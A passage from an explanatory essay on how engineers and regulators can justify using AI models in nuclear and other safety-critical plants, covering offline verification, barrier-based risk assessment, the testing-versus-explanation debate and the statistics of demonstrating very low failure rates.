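Engineers sometimes have time to verify an AI system's output before anyone uses it. They can analyse a component it has designed, or test a planned sequence of actions on a digital twin, a computer model of the plant. Adelard argues that AI may be justifiable in such cases even if it fails very often, because one good design among many bad ones is enough, provided the evaluation can identify it.

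The more often a model proposes unsafe designs, the more accurate the evaluation that screens them has to be. Suppose only one design in 1,000 is safe, and the evaluation wrongly passes 1 per cent of the unsafe ones. It would pass about ten unsafe designs for each safe one. An evaluation on a digital twin also cannot reveal a danger that the twin's builders left out.

### Limiting the model to advice or offline work

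A duty holder can also keep the model out of what Bye calls the control loop, the functions that directly influence the plant's state in real time. Engineers who use a model to plan maintenance, for example, have more time to consider its output than operators in a control room have. The model's errors can still affect the plant, because poor maintenance can leave a fault that stays hidden until someone needs the equipment.

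Innovation News Network's *Exploring AI in nuclear regulation* describes another example of offline work, a project in ONR's sandbox on using AI to distinguish intermediate-level from low-level radioactive waste more precisely. This could greatly reduce storage costs. The use is promising because staff could measure a doubtful drum again before storing it, but a misclassified drum that nobody doubts could spend decades in the wrong store.

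Adelard generally rates the risk of systems that only inform or advise as low, but warns that it can be high if they could mislead operators about critical decisions. Earlier experiments showed that people often fail to reject wrong advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025), written by employees of the Norwegian energy company Equinor, criticises proposals that rely too heavily on the operator as the ultimate barrier.

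Ringstad and colleagues would instead assess AI as part of the barriers that oil and gas companies already maintain against major accidents. A model may be a barrier if it can shut down equipment. It may also affect other barriers by monitoring their condition or helping operators with safety-critical tasks. This approach would reveal, for instance, that a company planned to use the same model to schedule maintenance of a pressure-relief valve and to help operators diagnose rising pressure. A single error could then weaken two barriers the company had treated as independent. They acknowledge that the approach still needs practical tools.

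### Whether a safety case needs explanations

If these safeguards work, a safety case might not need to explain the model at all. Engineers have long been unsure how much weight to give explanation. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by specialists from aviation, rail and the car industry, lists explainability as one of seven main challenges for certification. The others include estimating the probability of failure and verifying the model.

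Bye comes close to the view that testing can replace explanation. He proposes restricting a model's inputs and outputs, testing it for its intended use, and using conventional back-up systems to handle the consequences of failure. The safety claim could then rest on the back-up systems instead of the AI.

The best argument for this view is that tests and operating records show what a model does, while a post-hoc explanation may misdescribe it. People already accept some systems on this basis, such as the Eurocontrol delay algorithm that flow managers in the TAPAS trial had come to trust.

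The other side replies that a good record is weak evidence about conditions that are not in it. If a dangerous condition occurs on average once in ten years, a three-year record has a 74 per cent chance of not including it. Ringstad and colleagues similarly point out that training data typically include plenty of normal operation and few incidents. They also criticise risk assessments that only test a model's predictions under laboratory-like conditions.

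A plant also cannot easily show by testing that a model is reliable enough. According to Bye, nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model fails less than once in a million demands, the plant would need about 3 million realistic tests without a failure. At one test a minute, that would take almost six years, and the plant would have to start again after retraining the model.

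Conventional software has the same problem in principle, but its testers can concentrate on boundary values, such as temperatures just above and below an alarm limit. Adelard points out that this works because testers understand how the program behaves between those values. Learned models have failed on inputs far from any boundary a tester would think to check. Even a conventional test programme therefore depends on knowing how the system works, which is perhaps the strongest argument for explanation.

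Those who favour testing have two good replies. First, current explanation tools do not solve the problem of rare conditions either, since a heat map of today's image does not show how the model will respond to one it has never seen. Second, the model may not need to be so reliable if it has an independent back-up. If the model fails dangerously once in 100 demands and the back-up once in 10,000, both will fail together once in a million demands. The plant could then support its claim about the model with about 300 failure-free tests instead of 3 million.

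However, this calculation assumes that the model and the back-up fail independently. The tests cannot rule out that a single stuck thermometer or power cut would make both fail. Someone has to trace the cables, work out what the two systems share, and write down an argument for their independence that others can check.

A safety case can therefore omit an explanation of each output, but it still has to give reasons to believe the system is safe. Those reasons can concern the plant and its barriers if there is enough protection around the model, but the less protection there is, the more of them have to concern the model itself. Adelard expects that plants may only be able to justify safety-critical uses of models that are easier to explain, even if these perform less well. It also acknowledges that the restrictions could become so strict that AI offers no advantage over conventional equipment.

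### Decisions that still need a reason

A decision to weaken a safeguard needs a reason that a person can check, because the safeguard can no longer contain an error in that decision. Suppose the valve model's output suggests that the plant could reduce the minimum flow from 50 to 45. A stop on the valve cannot protect the plant from this change, because the change would move the stop itself. But an engineer can put 45 into the formula, find that the water would reach 51.5 °C on the worst summer day, and reject the change. The same applies to decisions to run a reactor closer to its limits, as in the RegLab case, or to inspect a pipe less often.

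A decision to do nothing can be just as risky. If a model rates a damaged pump as healthy and the plant returns it to service, a monitor has no unusual action to block. The plant should have other evidence that the pump is sound, such as an inspection. Organisations also need a reason before they take an irreversible action, such as sealing a waste drum in a permanent store.

The reason can come from outside the model. If a model finds a better maintenance schedule in a way that nobody can follow, engineers might still be able to justify it from what they know about how the equipment wears. If they cannot, the plant should keep the old schedule. Acting on a model's suggestion of an extra inspection needs much less justification, as long as the inspection is safe and does not take staff away from more important work.
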